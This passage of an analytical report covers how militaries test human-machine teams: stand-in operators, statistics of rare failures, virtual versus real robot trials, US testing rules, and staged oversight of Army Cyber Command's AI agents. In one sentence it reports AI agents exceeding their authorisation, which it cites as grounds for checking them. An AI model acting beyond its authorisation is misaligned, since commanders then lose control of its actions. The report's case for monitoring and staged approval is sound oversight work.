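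A script contains only the errors its writers thought of. In the road-watching trial, most of those errors came at dusk or when vehicles were behind trees, where people struggle too. Software that has learned from examples can fail in other conditions. It might misread every truck with a certain colour of tarpaulin, in good light and with high confidence, because its training pictures included no such trucks. A leader who has learned to double-check only at dusk would have no reason to check those reports. Every vehicle running that software would make the same mistake, so a company might receive a dozen false reports that seem to confirm one another. A script that spreads its errors at random would almost never produce so many matching reports.

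Developers can narrow this gap by running an early version of the software on real camera footage and having the stand-in deliver the software's reports, mistakes included. The trial would then contain errors that nobody predicted, but only those that version made on that footage.

Recordings cannot show what a machine will do when it chooses its own actions. In 2026 AI developers reported several cases of their own agents doing more than they were authorised to do, which is evidence against assuming that a machine will stay within its commander's intent. A Wizard of Oz trial cannot support that assumption if the hidden operator must choose from a list of permitted replies, because the operator has no way to overstep.

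### Failures too rare to see in a trial

A machine that completes 30 missions without a failure may still fail often. If it fails on a fraction p of missions, and the missions are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 30 is (1 − p)^30. At a failure rate of 10 percent, that chance is about 4 percent, which is unlikely but possible. Statisticians usually treat rates as ruled out when they would produce the observed result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that 30 clean missions leave open is therefore just under 10 percent. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer for any large number of missions, n:

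highest compatible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

| Missions without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

If the synthetic pilot in Cooke and colleagues' experiment really stopped responding on 8 percent of missions, a trial of ten missions would have had a 43 percent chance of missing the problem, and a trial of 30 missions an 8 percent chance.

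Some military failures are too rare for any practical trial to rule out. The two Patriot shootdowns came in a campaign of about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one for every 20,000. To rule out a rate that high, the US Army would have needed about 60,000 sorties without a shootdown, more than in the whole campaign.

The rule applies only to what was present in the trial. When a hidden operator stands in for the software, thirty clean missions give some information about the crew but none about how often the software will fail. Planted errors provide more information about the crew, because each one is a separate test of the crew's checking and a single mission can contain several. But frequent planted errors keep a crew alert, so the trial may overstate the share of errors that crews will catch once a machine rarely fails.

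### When an update voids the result

A more accurate version of the software can make a team perform worse. Say the old version misidentifies 10 of 100 vehicles, all at dusk. The crew has learned to check every dusk report and catches nine of the errors, so one gets through. An update halves the errors to five, but three of them now occur in daylight, when the crew doesn't check. The crew catches the two at dusk and misses the other three.

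If the Pentagon fields language models within 30 days of their release, as it wants to, the results of a six-month trial could be for software several versions old. Findings about how much soldiers can carry or how many radio networks they can follow would still apply, but those about error rates, calibrated trust and the number of machines per operator might not.

Developers can get an early warning that the old trial results may no longer apply by running the old and new versions on the same stored footage and listing the vehicles on which their answers differ. If the new version makes new errors where crews have stopped checking, the old results no longer describe how the team performs. Those results are safer to use if the two versions give the same answers almost everywhere, although the footage may not include the cases that matter most.

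### The same task on a screen and in real buildings

Few experiments have run the same human-robot task both virtually and physically. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, September 2026) reports one of them. Most of the researchers are at Oakland University in Michigan, and one works for the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, which supported the research.

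Each participant guarded two servers in separate campus buildings, with a small wheeled robot patrolling each server room. The robots sent video to a monitoring room and alerts to the participant's phone when they detected a "hacker", who needed 30 seconds at the keyboard to take over a server. Participants could interrupt a hacker by coming within a metre, but then had to spend 15 seconds securing the server again, or 30 if the hacker had already taken it over. They also had to stop the servers from overheating. They could cool a server from the monitoring room until it reached 80°C, but above that they had to walk to it.

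The researchers randomly assigned 14 people to the real buildings and 14 to a copy of them on a computer screen. They built the copy from the buildings' plans, gave the virtual robots the same speeds and patrol routes as the real ones, and matched each participant's virtual walking speed to their measured walking pace. Everyone did three 15-minute trials. During pauses, the researchers measured situation awareness by asking about the current and future state of the buildings. After each trial, participants rated their trust, their workload and how present they felt in the setting.

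The results below are from the last trial. For some measures, the paper ranks all 28 people from lowest to highest and gives each group's average rank, which would be 14.5 for both if the groups did not differ.

| | Real buildings | Virtual buildings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for keeping hackers out | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Trust (average rank) | 15.4 | 13.6 | 0.58 |
| Situation awareness (average rank) | 14.2 | 14.8 | 0.84 |
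| Overall workload (0 to 100) | 69.6 | 58.3 | 0.046 |
| Mental demand (average rank) | 10.2 | 18.8 | 0.004 |
| Physical demand (average rank) | 19.9 | 9.1 | below 0.001 |

Overall workload was 11.3 points higher in the real buildings, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary around their average). The evidence for this difference is weak, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 22 points, and Dallas and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload when they analysed all three trials together.

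There is stronger evidence that the two groups worked hard in different ways. People who walked between buildings unsurprisingly reported more physical demand than people at a computer, but the virtual group reported more mental demand. The difference in mental demand would remain significant after a standard correction for testing all six parts of the workload scale. An army that used the virtual version to judge the job's workload could have overestimated the mental demand and missed the physical demand of walking.

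The groups also used different strategies. In the real buildings, most participants treated the monitoring room as a base and watched the screens. Participants in the virtual buildings more often patrolled between the server rooms and tried to predict where the next hacker would appear. Those in the real buildings may have favored the monitoring room because it saved them from walking. Several virtual participants complained that they moved too slowly, even though the software used their own walking speed.

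The groups also differed in their mental models, or ideas of what the robots were and could do. Participants in the real buildings described the robots as limited tools, such as "pagers" or "glorified security cameras". The virtual group more often called them assistants, and one participant who criticised a robot for missing a hacker called it "a pretty bad teammate". Trust scores were similar, but people in the real buildings linked their trust to sharing a room with the robots, while the virtual group based its trust on whether the alerts had been accurate. People in the real buildings also preferred to confirm an alert with their own eyes and were unwilling to trust the robots fully with sensitive information.

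These differences come from interviews and from what participants said aloud as they worked. The two researchers who sorted the comments into themes knew which setting each person had been in, so their expectations may have influenced the results. The paper also doesn't report how many people used each strategy. Researchers could check the most important difference by measuring how long each participant spent in the monitoring room.

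### Why no significant difference does not mean no difference

Dallas and colleagues conclude that participants "achieved identical outcomes through fundamentally different thought processes", and that virtual trials are a good proxy for performance. The study found no significant difference in performance, trust or situation awareness, but it was too small to show that the outcomes were identical and would probably have missed quite large differences.

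A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is approximately

2.8 × √(2 / n) standard deviations

With 14 people in each group, this gives 1.06 standard deviations, and a more exact calculation for small samples gives about 1.1. On the workload scale, that is almost 16 points out of 100. If the true difference between the settings were half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in four. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 64 people per group.

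The virtual group's performance score for keeping hackers out was 0.03 higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference running from 0.03 lower to 0.09 higher. An army that considered a difference of 0.05 important could not conclude from these data that the settings were equivalent, because the interval includes differences larger than that.

To show equivalence, researchers would first decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to show that the true difference is smaller. With a limit of half a standard deviation, they would need about 70 people per group, assuming the two settings produced the same results on average.

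Small studies also tend to exaggerate the differences they do find. With 14 people per group, a difference has to exceed about 0.78 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The workload difference barely exceeded that threshold, so the true difference may well be smaller.

The same caution applies to another finding in the paper. Participants with better situation awareness performed better in the virtual buildings, but the researchers found no significant relationship in the real ones. They suggest that people who patrolled had to predict events, whereas those in the monitoring room depended more on how fast they could walk. This explanation is plausible, but each analysis used only 14 people, and the paper reports no test of whether the two relationships differed.

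### People who followed a robot that had just failed

A series of evacuation experiments found a much larger difference between virtual and physical settings. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited 129 people online to find their way out of a virtual building in a simulated emergency. Participants had to find the exit within a minute to "survive", and 90 chose to have a robot guide them. For 60 of those 90, the robot took a roundabout route or stopped where there was no exit.

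Participants then had to escape from a second building. Of the 60 people whose robot had failed, 29 chose to go without it, compared with one of the 30 whose robot had led them straight out.

The team then tried a similar experiment with a physical robot, reported in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* Forty-two volunteers, mostly students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. In some cases the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice, and in others it stopped and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. While the volunteers were reading in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come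 in through.

This time almost everyone relied on the robot. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not. Robinette gave R&D World a slightly different count, saying that three of the 42 left by the marked exit. The 95 percent confidence interval for 27 out of 29 is about 78 to 98 percent, far above the roughly 52 percent who kept their faulty robot in the virtual emergency.

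The change of setting may not explain the whole difference, because the online participants decided in advance whether to use the robot, while the volunteers met it in a smoky hallway. But Wagner and colleagues had also run a virtual version that matched the hallway experiment more closely. In that version, a robot led people to a meeting room by a roundabout route, then offered to guide them out when an emergency followed. It also produced a large fall in trust.

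The researchers offer several possible explanations. Many volunteers never noticed the exit sign because they were concentrating on the robot, so they may not have realised they had a choice. Stress may also make people readier to accept directions. But some volunteers treated the emergency as part of the experiment or did not feel in immediate danger, so they saw no harm in following the robot. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know which setting is closer to a real emergency.

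Even within the virtual experiments, the results depended on what was at stake for participants. In a version that offered a cash bonus for a quick escape, the number following the robot fell by only 30 percent after a failure, although people reported trusting it much less. Some said a bad guide was better than none.

Virtual trials are therefore a poor way to predict whether soldiers will stop relying on a machine after it fails. They work better for questions that depend mainly on information a screen reproduces well, such as whether people can read a display or understand a signal.

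### From an exercise to mortal danger

Problems that appear when soldiers are safe will probably remain in combat, and many will get worse. Severe stress impairs vigilance, memory and reasoning, so a crew that can barely keep up with four robots in an exercise is unlikely to manage them under fire. Good results are less certain to carry over, since the 13 soldiers whose workload ratings stayed stable in the Army's two-week simulation had no reason to fear for their lives.

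Choices between personal safety and the mission are the hardest to predict from exercises. In the Army's 2024 trial, soldiers often opened fire before the robots did, although the robots were supposed to meet the enemy first. Real bullets might make soldiers more willing to wait behind the robots, or quicker to shoot. The evacuation experiments also do not establish whether fear makes people depend on a machine more or less.

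Researchers cannot settle such questions by putting people in real danger, and simulated danger works only if they believe it is real. Wagner (2021) points out in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that participants know they are in an experiment, and that a convincing false emergency could cause a harmful panic. Researchers also try to finish within a few days because word that the emergency is fake can spread quickly around a university, as it would in a battalion.

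Virtual reality headsets may offer a compromise. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which participants meet a physical robot, then put on a headset and see a copy of the same room. Special footwear lets them walk through virtual buildings, where a gunman or a fire interrupts their tour. The robot then leads them past clearly marked exits.

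The design addresses one weakness of the smoke experiment, where participants may have followed the robot past an exit because they didn't know they were allowed to leave without it. Before the emergency, the robot tells participants that they may use any exit and has them lead the way out of a building. The system can also track eye movements, pupil size and grip strength, which may help to show whether participants are afraid. The paper describes the method and a plan to compare the results with physical experiments, but it reports no results.

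Some military training already frightens people, so armies could also add a short task with a machine to a survival course or a live-fire exercise, provided it did not make the training more dangerous. This would show how soldiers use the machine when they are afraid, though they would still know that the instructors were not trying to kill them.

### From a cooperative trial to an enemy that adapts

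An average error rate is useful only while the enemy behaves as it did in the trial. Suppose that in a trial a machine misreads 8 of the 20 hostile vehicles that pass behind trees at dusk and 2 of the other 80, for an average error rate of 10 percent. An enemy that discovers this will send all its vehicles behind trees at dusk, and the same machine's error rate will rise to 40 percent.

This also limits the rule of three, which assumes that the failure rate is the same in use as in the trial. If a system completes three thousand missions without a failure against an opponent that never looks for weaknesses, that is little evidence that it will be reliable against one that does.

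Groups that score equally in a trial can also have different weaknesses. Participants in the two versions of Dallas and colleagues' task scored about the same, but an intruder who had watched them could exploit each group differently. The intruder could block the video or attack the other building, a long walk away, if participants stayed in the monitoring room. If they patrolled instead, the intruder could wait until they had left a server room. Researchers who had only the virtual results would prepare for the wrong attack.

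Some findings should still hold against an enemy that adapts. A weakness that an ordinary opponent discovers by accident will still be there for a determined one to find. The enemy also cannot change how much a drone's batteries weigh or how long a soldier takes to read a message. But it can make messages more frequent or less reliable, so measurements of how many machines a crew can direct are less certain to hold in combat.

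At Fort Hood in 2022, the opposing soldiers could change their tactics in response to the robots, which made that trial more informative than one with a scripted enemy. Trial organisers could go further by telling the opposing force how the machine works, giving it several attempts and rewarding it for finding failures. They would then report the human-machine team's score for each attempt separately. If the score was still falling at the last attempt, the trial ended before the opposing force had finished learning.

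### What a stand-in can refute or rank

Supporters of stand-ins can reply that a trial can be useful without predicting performance, by showing that an assumption is false or that one design is better than another. Either result could save an army from an expensive mistake.

A failed trial can refute an assumption if the stand-in was at least as capable as the planned machine in every way that mattered, the trial was no harder than the operation, and the stand-in itself didn't cause the failure. At Fort Carson, for example, the old troop carriers may have made the robots' weapons unsteady. If Dallas and colleagues' virtual participants had often reached the servers too late, the awkward controls might have been the cause.

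The smoke experiment meets these conditions. It tested the assumption that people will stop following a robot once they have seen it fail, and almost everyone kept following it. The hidden operator does not weaken the result, because the assumption is about people's behaviour, not the robot's abilities. The virtual experiments had given the assumption some support, which shows why a success with a stand-in deserves less weight than a failure. The smoke experiment refutes the assumption only for people like its volunteers. Soldiers who have practised looking for another way out might do better, so an army would have to test them separately.

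A test with a stand-in can also refute an assumption that might hold for a more capable finished machine. For example, the cavalry platoon's finding about control vehicles could stop applying once robots no longer need remote drivers.

Ranking designs requires less realism than predicting scores, because an error that affects every design equally does not change their order. Wagner (2021) describes how his team compared six robots that directed people with signs, displays or moving arms, first using recorded simulations, then using videos of a physical robot and a robot in the room. The results differed little, and a robot with two arms gave the clearest directions in all three settings. The task was to understand a gesture, and a picture conveys most of what a person needs for that.

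Changing the conditions can also alter how much better one design performs than another without changing which performs better. In another virtual experiment that Wagner describes, either one robot led people all the way to an exit or several robots directed them from one to the next. More people followed the single robot under all four conditions tested. The gap was 48 percentage points when nothing else had gone wrong, but only about 9 when the robot had already made a mistake and a crowd was running the other way. A buyer could use this result to choose between the designs, but not to predict how many people either would save.

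The ranking of two designs can reverse when the stand-in leaves out something that affects one more than the other. Suppose a developer can improve either the monitoring room's video screens or the alerts on the participant's phone, but not both. Better alerts might help more in Dallas and colleagues' virtual buildings, where people tended to patrol, while better video might help more in the real buildings, where most people stayed near the screens. The developer could check by testing both improvements in both settings, with enough people to detect a difference between them. If the ranking is the same, the virtual buildings are a reasonable place to compare similar improvements. If it reverses, the developer should base that choice on tests in the real buildings.

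## How much evidence should be required before fielding?

No trial can remove all doubt about how a crew and its machine will perform in combat, so someone has to decide how much doubt to accept. In the United States, a directive on autonomous weapons and a testing manual govern that decision. Both cover the people as well as the machine, but neither sets a minimum score for the team.

### What the rules ask of the people and the machine together

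The US policy on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and now in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the current version also keeps the rule that commanders and operators must use these weapons "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, though, and an operator with a few seconds for each target has little chance to be careful.

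The directive may soon change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September with no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known to be in force.

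Senator Ruben Gallego fears that a hurried update will weaken the directive. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credits the current version with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, let people stop them and resist enemy manipulation. Gallego (2026) asks how the new version will prevent friendly fire, and doubts that 90 days is enough time to analyse the risks. He also warns that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, to get the host country to restrict US access to its bases or airspace. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* reports that the presidential memorandum still requires tests of AI systems for security and reliability.

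The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, and CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, listed it as current policy. Every test plan must include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must assess how well users can "predict and interpret actions" of the system, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and whether users can "recognize and react to unexpected" behaviour in time to prevent harm to the mission.

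A team could meet these requirements and still perform worse than its software alone, because the manual does not require testing the team against both the human alone and the machine alone. Each programme sets its own pass marks. The manual also defines workload as the amount of work the system can handle, not the demand on the operator, although elsewhere it calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

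A bigger problem is that the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and the Pentagon intends to extend it once testing methods for the other kinds mature. The manual would therefore cover the camera software on a road-watching vehicle, but not the language model that US Central Command used to generate targets in Iran, or a planning aid such as COA-GPT. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development, but CSIAC explains that guidebooks describe how to meet the requirements the Pentagon sets in manuals.

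Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. The directive puts into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. Under two of them, the ministry must assess a system's effects on people throughout the system's life, and the people who work with the system must have an appropriate understanding of it and its outputs. A trial could test that understanding by pausing at unexpected moments to ask operators what the system will do next.

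US programmes do not always follow existing guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common these problems are.

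### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut back the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently oversees the testing of major weapons. Kane and Chaudhry report that he cut its staff roughly in half and allowed seven days for the cuts. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, put the cut to the office's resources at 80 percent. In his memorandum ordering the cuts, Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that made it harder to deliver weapons quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

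Operational testing continued after the cuts. Under the manual, test agencies in the armed services plan and run the tests, and the director's office reviews the test plans for programmes on an oversight list. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from that list. The services can still test those systems, but they no longer need the office to approve their test plans.

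Schmidt and Guertin were the last two directors before the cuts, and Schmidt approved the testing manual five months before Hegseth's order. They favour faster fielding and more automated testing. But they argue that dismissing experienced testers before the automated tools are reliable could leave the Pentagon with neither experienced testers nor reliable tools. They also argue that less testing may slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon whose limits they don't know.

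As former directors, Schmidt and Guertin have a stake in the office's reputation, and they don't name a commander who refused a system because it was untested. Hegseth's case also needs evidence that the functions he removed were adding delay without preventing failures. The Pentagon could check by comparing failures after fielding in the programmes it dropped from the list with those in similar programmes it kept. The comparison would have to allow for the possibility that the office dropped the least risky programmes first.

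Testing can improve without becoming slower. In December 2025, the GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies, partly to get weapons to troops faster, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon is adopting AI faster than it can evaluate it. On 1 May 2026, it increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier AI models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without adding evaluation staff or equipment to match. They say it relies on suppliers' own benchmarks to judge what the models can do. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a subcommittee to oversee AI, but the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three by August. The office that works on AI assurance has lost staff. The GAO likewise found that in February the Pentagon's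 Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to certify software as secure enough for a military network more quickly, because a model may be out of date before the current process ends. They would keep a separate test of whether the software does what its supplier claims, with some of that work done at universities and federally funded research centres. The tests would include experiments on how closely operators check the software's output at the pace of real operations. Passing the security check alone would show that the software was unlikely to compromise the network, but not whether its targets were correct.

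New organisations may take over some of the testing. Hegseth wants an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the military's scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The interim deadlines described in the article concern robotics careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, not testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command and give it operational test authority, though that provision may not become law.

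Putting testers and users in one organisation would let them tell each other about problems quickly. But if that organisation also has a deadline for fielding the machines, its leaders will have a reason to overlook bad results. Congress could reduce this risk by having someone outside the organisation set the pass marks and publish the scores.

### Should soldiers learn on unfinished machines?

Supporters of early use argue that soldiers cannot learn to work with machines they do not have, and that an army that waits gives its opponents time to gain experience. Ryseff's case for repeated practice with prototypes is one version of this argument. In another, reported by Military Times, retired US Army leaders Dave Rowland and Brian Hester say brigades should train with large numbers of autonomous systems at their home bases before the technology is perfect. They argue that autonomy matters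 only once a brigade has enough machines to change how it fights. If so, a brigade cannot learn everything it needs to from a trial with two or three robots.

The Pentagon makes a related argument about weapons that soldiers need now. In September 2026 Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delaying a counter-drone system alongside the risk of using it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that when tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or conditional approval while they finish the longer-term paperwork. They must also accept test results from another service that has approved the same system for the same use.

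People may die while a system is being tested, and a simple calculation can show when a trial is worth the delay. Suppose a base faces 20 attacking drones a month. Its present defences stop 12, a new system would stop 16, and every four drones that get through kill one person. Holding the new system back for a three-month trial would let 12 more drones through, and they would kill three people. Now suppose the new system might have a fault that would make it shoot down an aircraft carrying 20 friendly soldiers, and that the trial would reveal the fault. If the chance of such a fault is 10 percent, skipping the trial would lead to two deaths on average, fewer than the three from waiting, so the commander should use the system now. If the chance is 30 percent, the average rises to six, and the commander should wait.

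Without tests, the commander has little basis for choosing between 10 and 30 percent. Conditional approval could avoid much of this dilemma. The commander could use the system only when no friendly aircraft are flying nearby, and continue the trial at other times.

The case against early fielding is that it makes habits hard to change and failures hard to see. Soldiers who practise with an unreliable machine may learn to ignore it, and keep ignoring it after engineers have fixed it. If a machine works well in easy conditions, they may stop checking it, as the Patriot crews learned to trust their software. Once a force has built its bases, crews and doctrine around a machine, it has more reason to explain away bad results. Failures are harder to see in war because nobody has a list of correct answers to check against. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody can tell how many of Maven's identifications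 during the Iran campaign were correct.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans imply. Both distinguish use in an exercise from use in combat, and both would allow soldiers to work with unfinished machines. Rowland and Hester want units to find failures and refine their tactics at home before they take the machines to the Army's large training centres. Schmidt and Guertin would let front-line units act as "living testbeds", provided the trials are controlled and reversible.

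That distinction can disappear when a unit deploys. Its soldiers will want to take the machines they have trained with, and their commander may have sent the old equipment away. An army can preserve it by recording what each machine may be used for, naming the person who can extend that permission, and making sure the unit can still fight without the machine.

### From a stand-in to monitored use

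A programme can gather evidence in stages, so that each stage limits the harm a mistake could do in the next. The five stages below apply this to the road-watching robotic vehicle. They combine the testing manual with the lessons of earlier trials, but no published rule prescribes them, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Assumption tested | Evidence needed to proceed | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
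| Stand-in | Leaders will catch the machine's errors | They reject at least 80% of wrong reports and at most 5% of right ones | They succeed only when the hidden operator gives help the machine could not |
| Prototype in simulation | The team beats the leader alone and the software alone | The team scores highest on scenes the developers have never seen | The software alone does as well as the team |
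| Live exercise | The advantage survives fatigue, jamming and an enemy that adapts | The team keeps its lead on the last day and after the opposing force has learned the machine's weaknesses | Soldiers leave the machine behind, or its score is still falling when the exercise ends |
| Limited fielding | Leaders keep checking when errors are rare | A few units still catch planted errors after months of routine use | Serious errors get through, or a unit can no longer work without the machine |
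| Monitored use | Earlier results still apply | Error rates stay within the limits set before fielding | An update or a new enemy tactic causes errors where leaders have stopped checking |

The manual supports several of these requirements. It tells programmes to use simulation for dangerous and infrequent conditions, and to keep a set of test data that developers never see. For fielded systems, it requires a monitoring plan and criteria for retesting. Testers must also support measures such as returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem. The manual does not require the stand-in stage, the comparison with the human alone and the software alone, the planted errors or the reasons to stop.

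A reason to stop should lead to a specific change. If the software in the simulation does as well alone as with a leader, designers could give the leader a different part of the job or, if the law requires a human decision, look for better ways to help the leader spot errors. If soldiers leave the vehicle behind in the live exercise, the problem may be its speed or its batteries, which more accurate software would not fix.

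Limited fielding is the hardest stage to run safely because evaluators must test whether leaders still check the reporting vehicle's reports without causing an attack on a friendly vehicle. They could plant errors only in training periods between missions, or have software block any order to fire that follows a planted report. Completing 300 missions without a serious failure does not rule out a failure rate of about 1 percent. If a failure could kill friendly soldiers, that rate may be far too high, and the reporting vehicle should continue to operate without any link to a weapon.

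Frequent updates make it impractical to run every stage each time. A programme could repeat the simulation for every update and go back to a live exercise only if the new version makes different kinds of errors or gains a new task. Kane and Chaudhry likewise want testers to repeat adversarial tests for each new version of a model. The simulation may still omit the conditions in which the new version fails, so monitoring in the field has to continue.

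In an emergency, a commander may decide to skip a stage. The commander should then record the untested assumption and use the machine only where its failure would do little harm. For example, a vehicle that has not been through a live exercise could watch a road that a human patrol is also watching.

### Army Cyber Command's AI agents

Army Cyber Command keeps a human in the loop for all of its AI agents' work for now, but may eventually let them work unsupervised one task at a time. In October 2026 its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described how staff watch the agents perform routine tasks. A governance board then decides whether an agent may continue a given task without human intervention. Ceder reports that every agent has the same work role as a human, and that the command trains agents for those roles the way it trains people. Teams of agents check in daily with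 a human team.

This resembles limited fielding, because the agents do real work under supervision and the command can withhold permission for one task without stopping the others. The board is especially important if the agents use generative AI, as most current agents do, because the Pentagon's testing manual would not cover them. Eubank did not say what evidence the board requires or what would make it withdraw permission.

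Eubank also said that an agent could complete in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. That is the command's own claim, and he gave no figures for the quality of the work or the time people spent checking it. Six months is about 130 working days, so the agent would be about 65 times faster. If a person needed 20 working days to check the result, the job would take 22 days and be only about six times faster. That would still be a large improvement, but the command could get the rest of the gain only by reducing the checking.

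The board should require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose it watches an agent sort 300 security alerts without an error. The agent's true error rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean 100 mistakes if it sorted 10,000 alerts a day. Analysts might accept that error rate if they could correct the mistakes later. They should demand much more evidence before letting an agent disconnect computers, because a single mistake could cut off a unit during an operation.

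The board would also need to keep checking tasks after it had released them. Eubank spoke of watching the agents "learn and grow", and an agent that changes may become less reliable than it was when the board released the task. If analysts checked a random 500 of the 10,000 alerts each day, they would expect to find about five mistakes at an error rate of 1 percent and 15 at a rate of 3 percent. The board could decide in advance to put a human back in the loop for that task if analysts found more than ten mistakes a day on several days.
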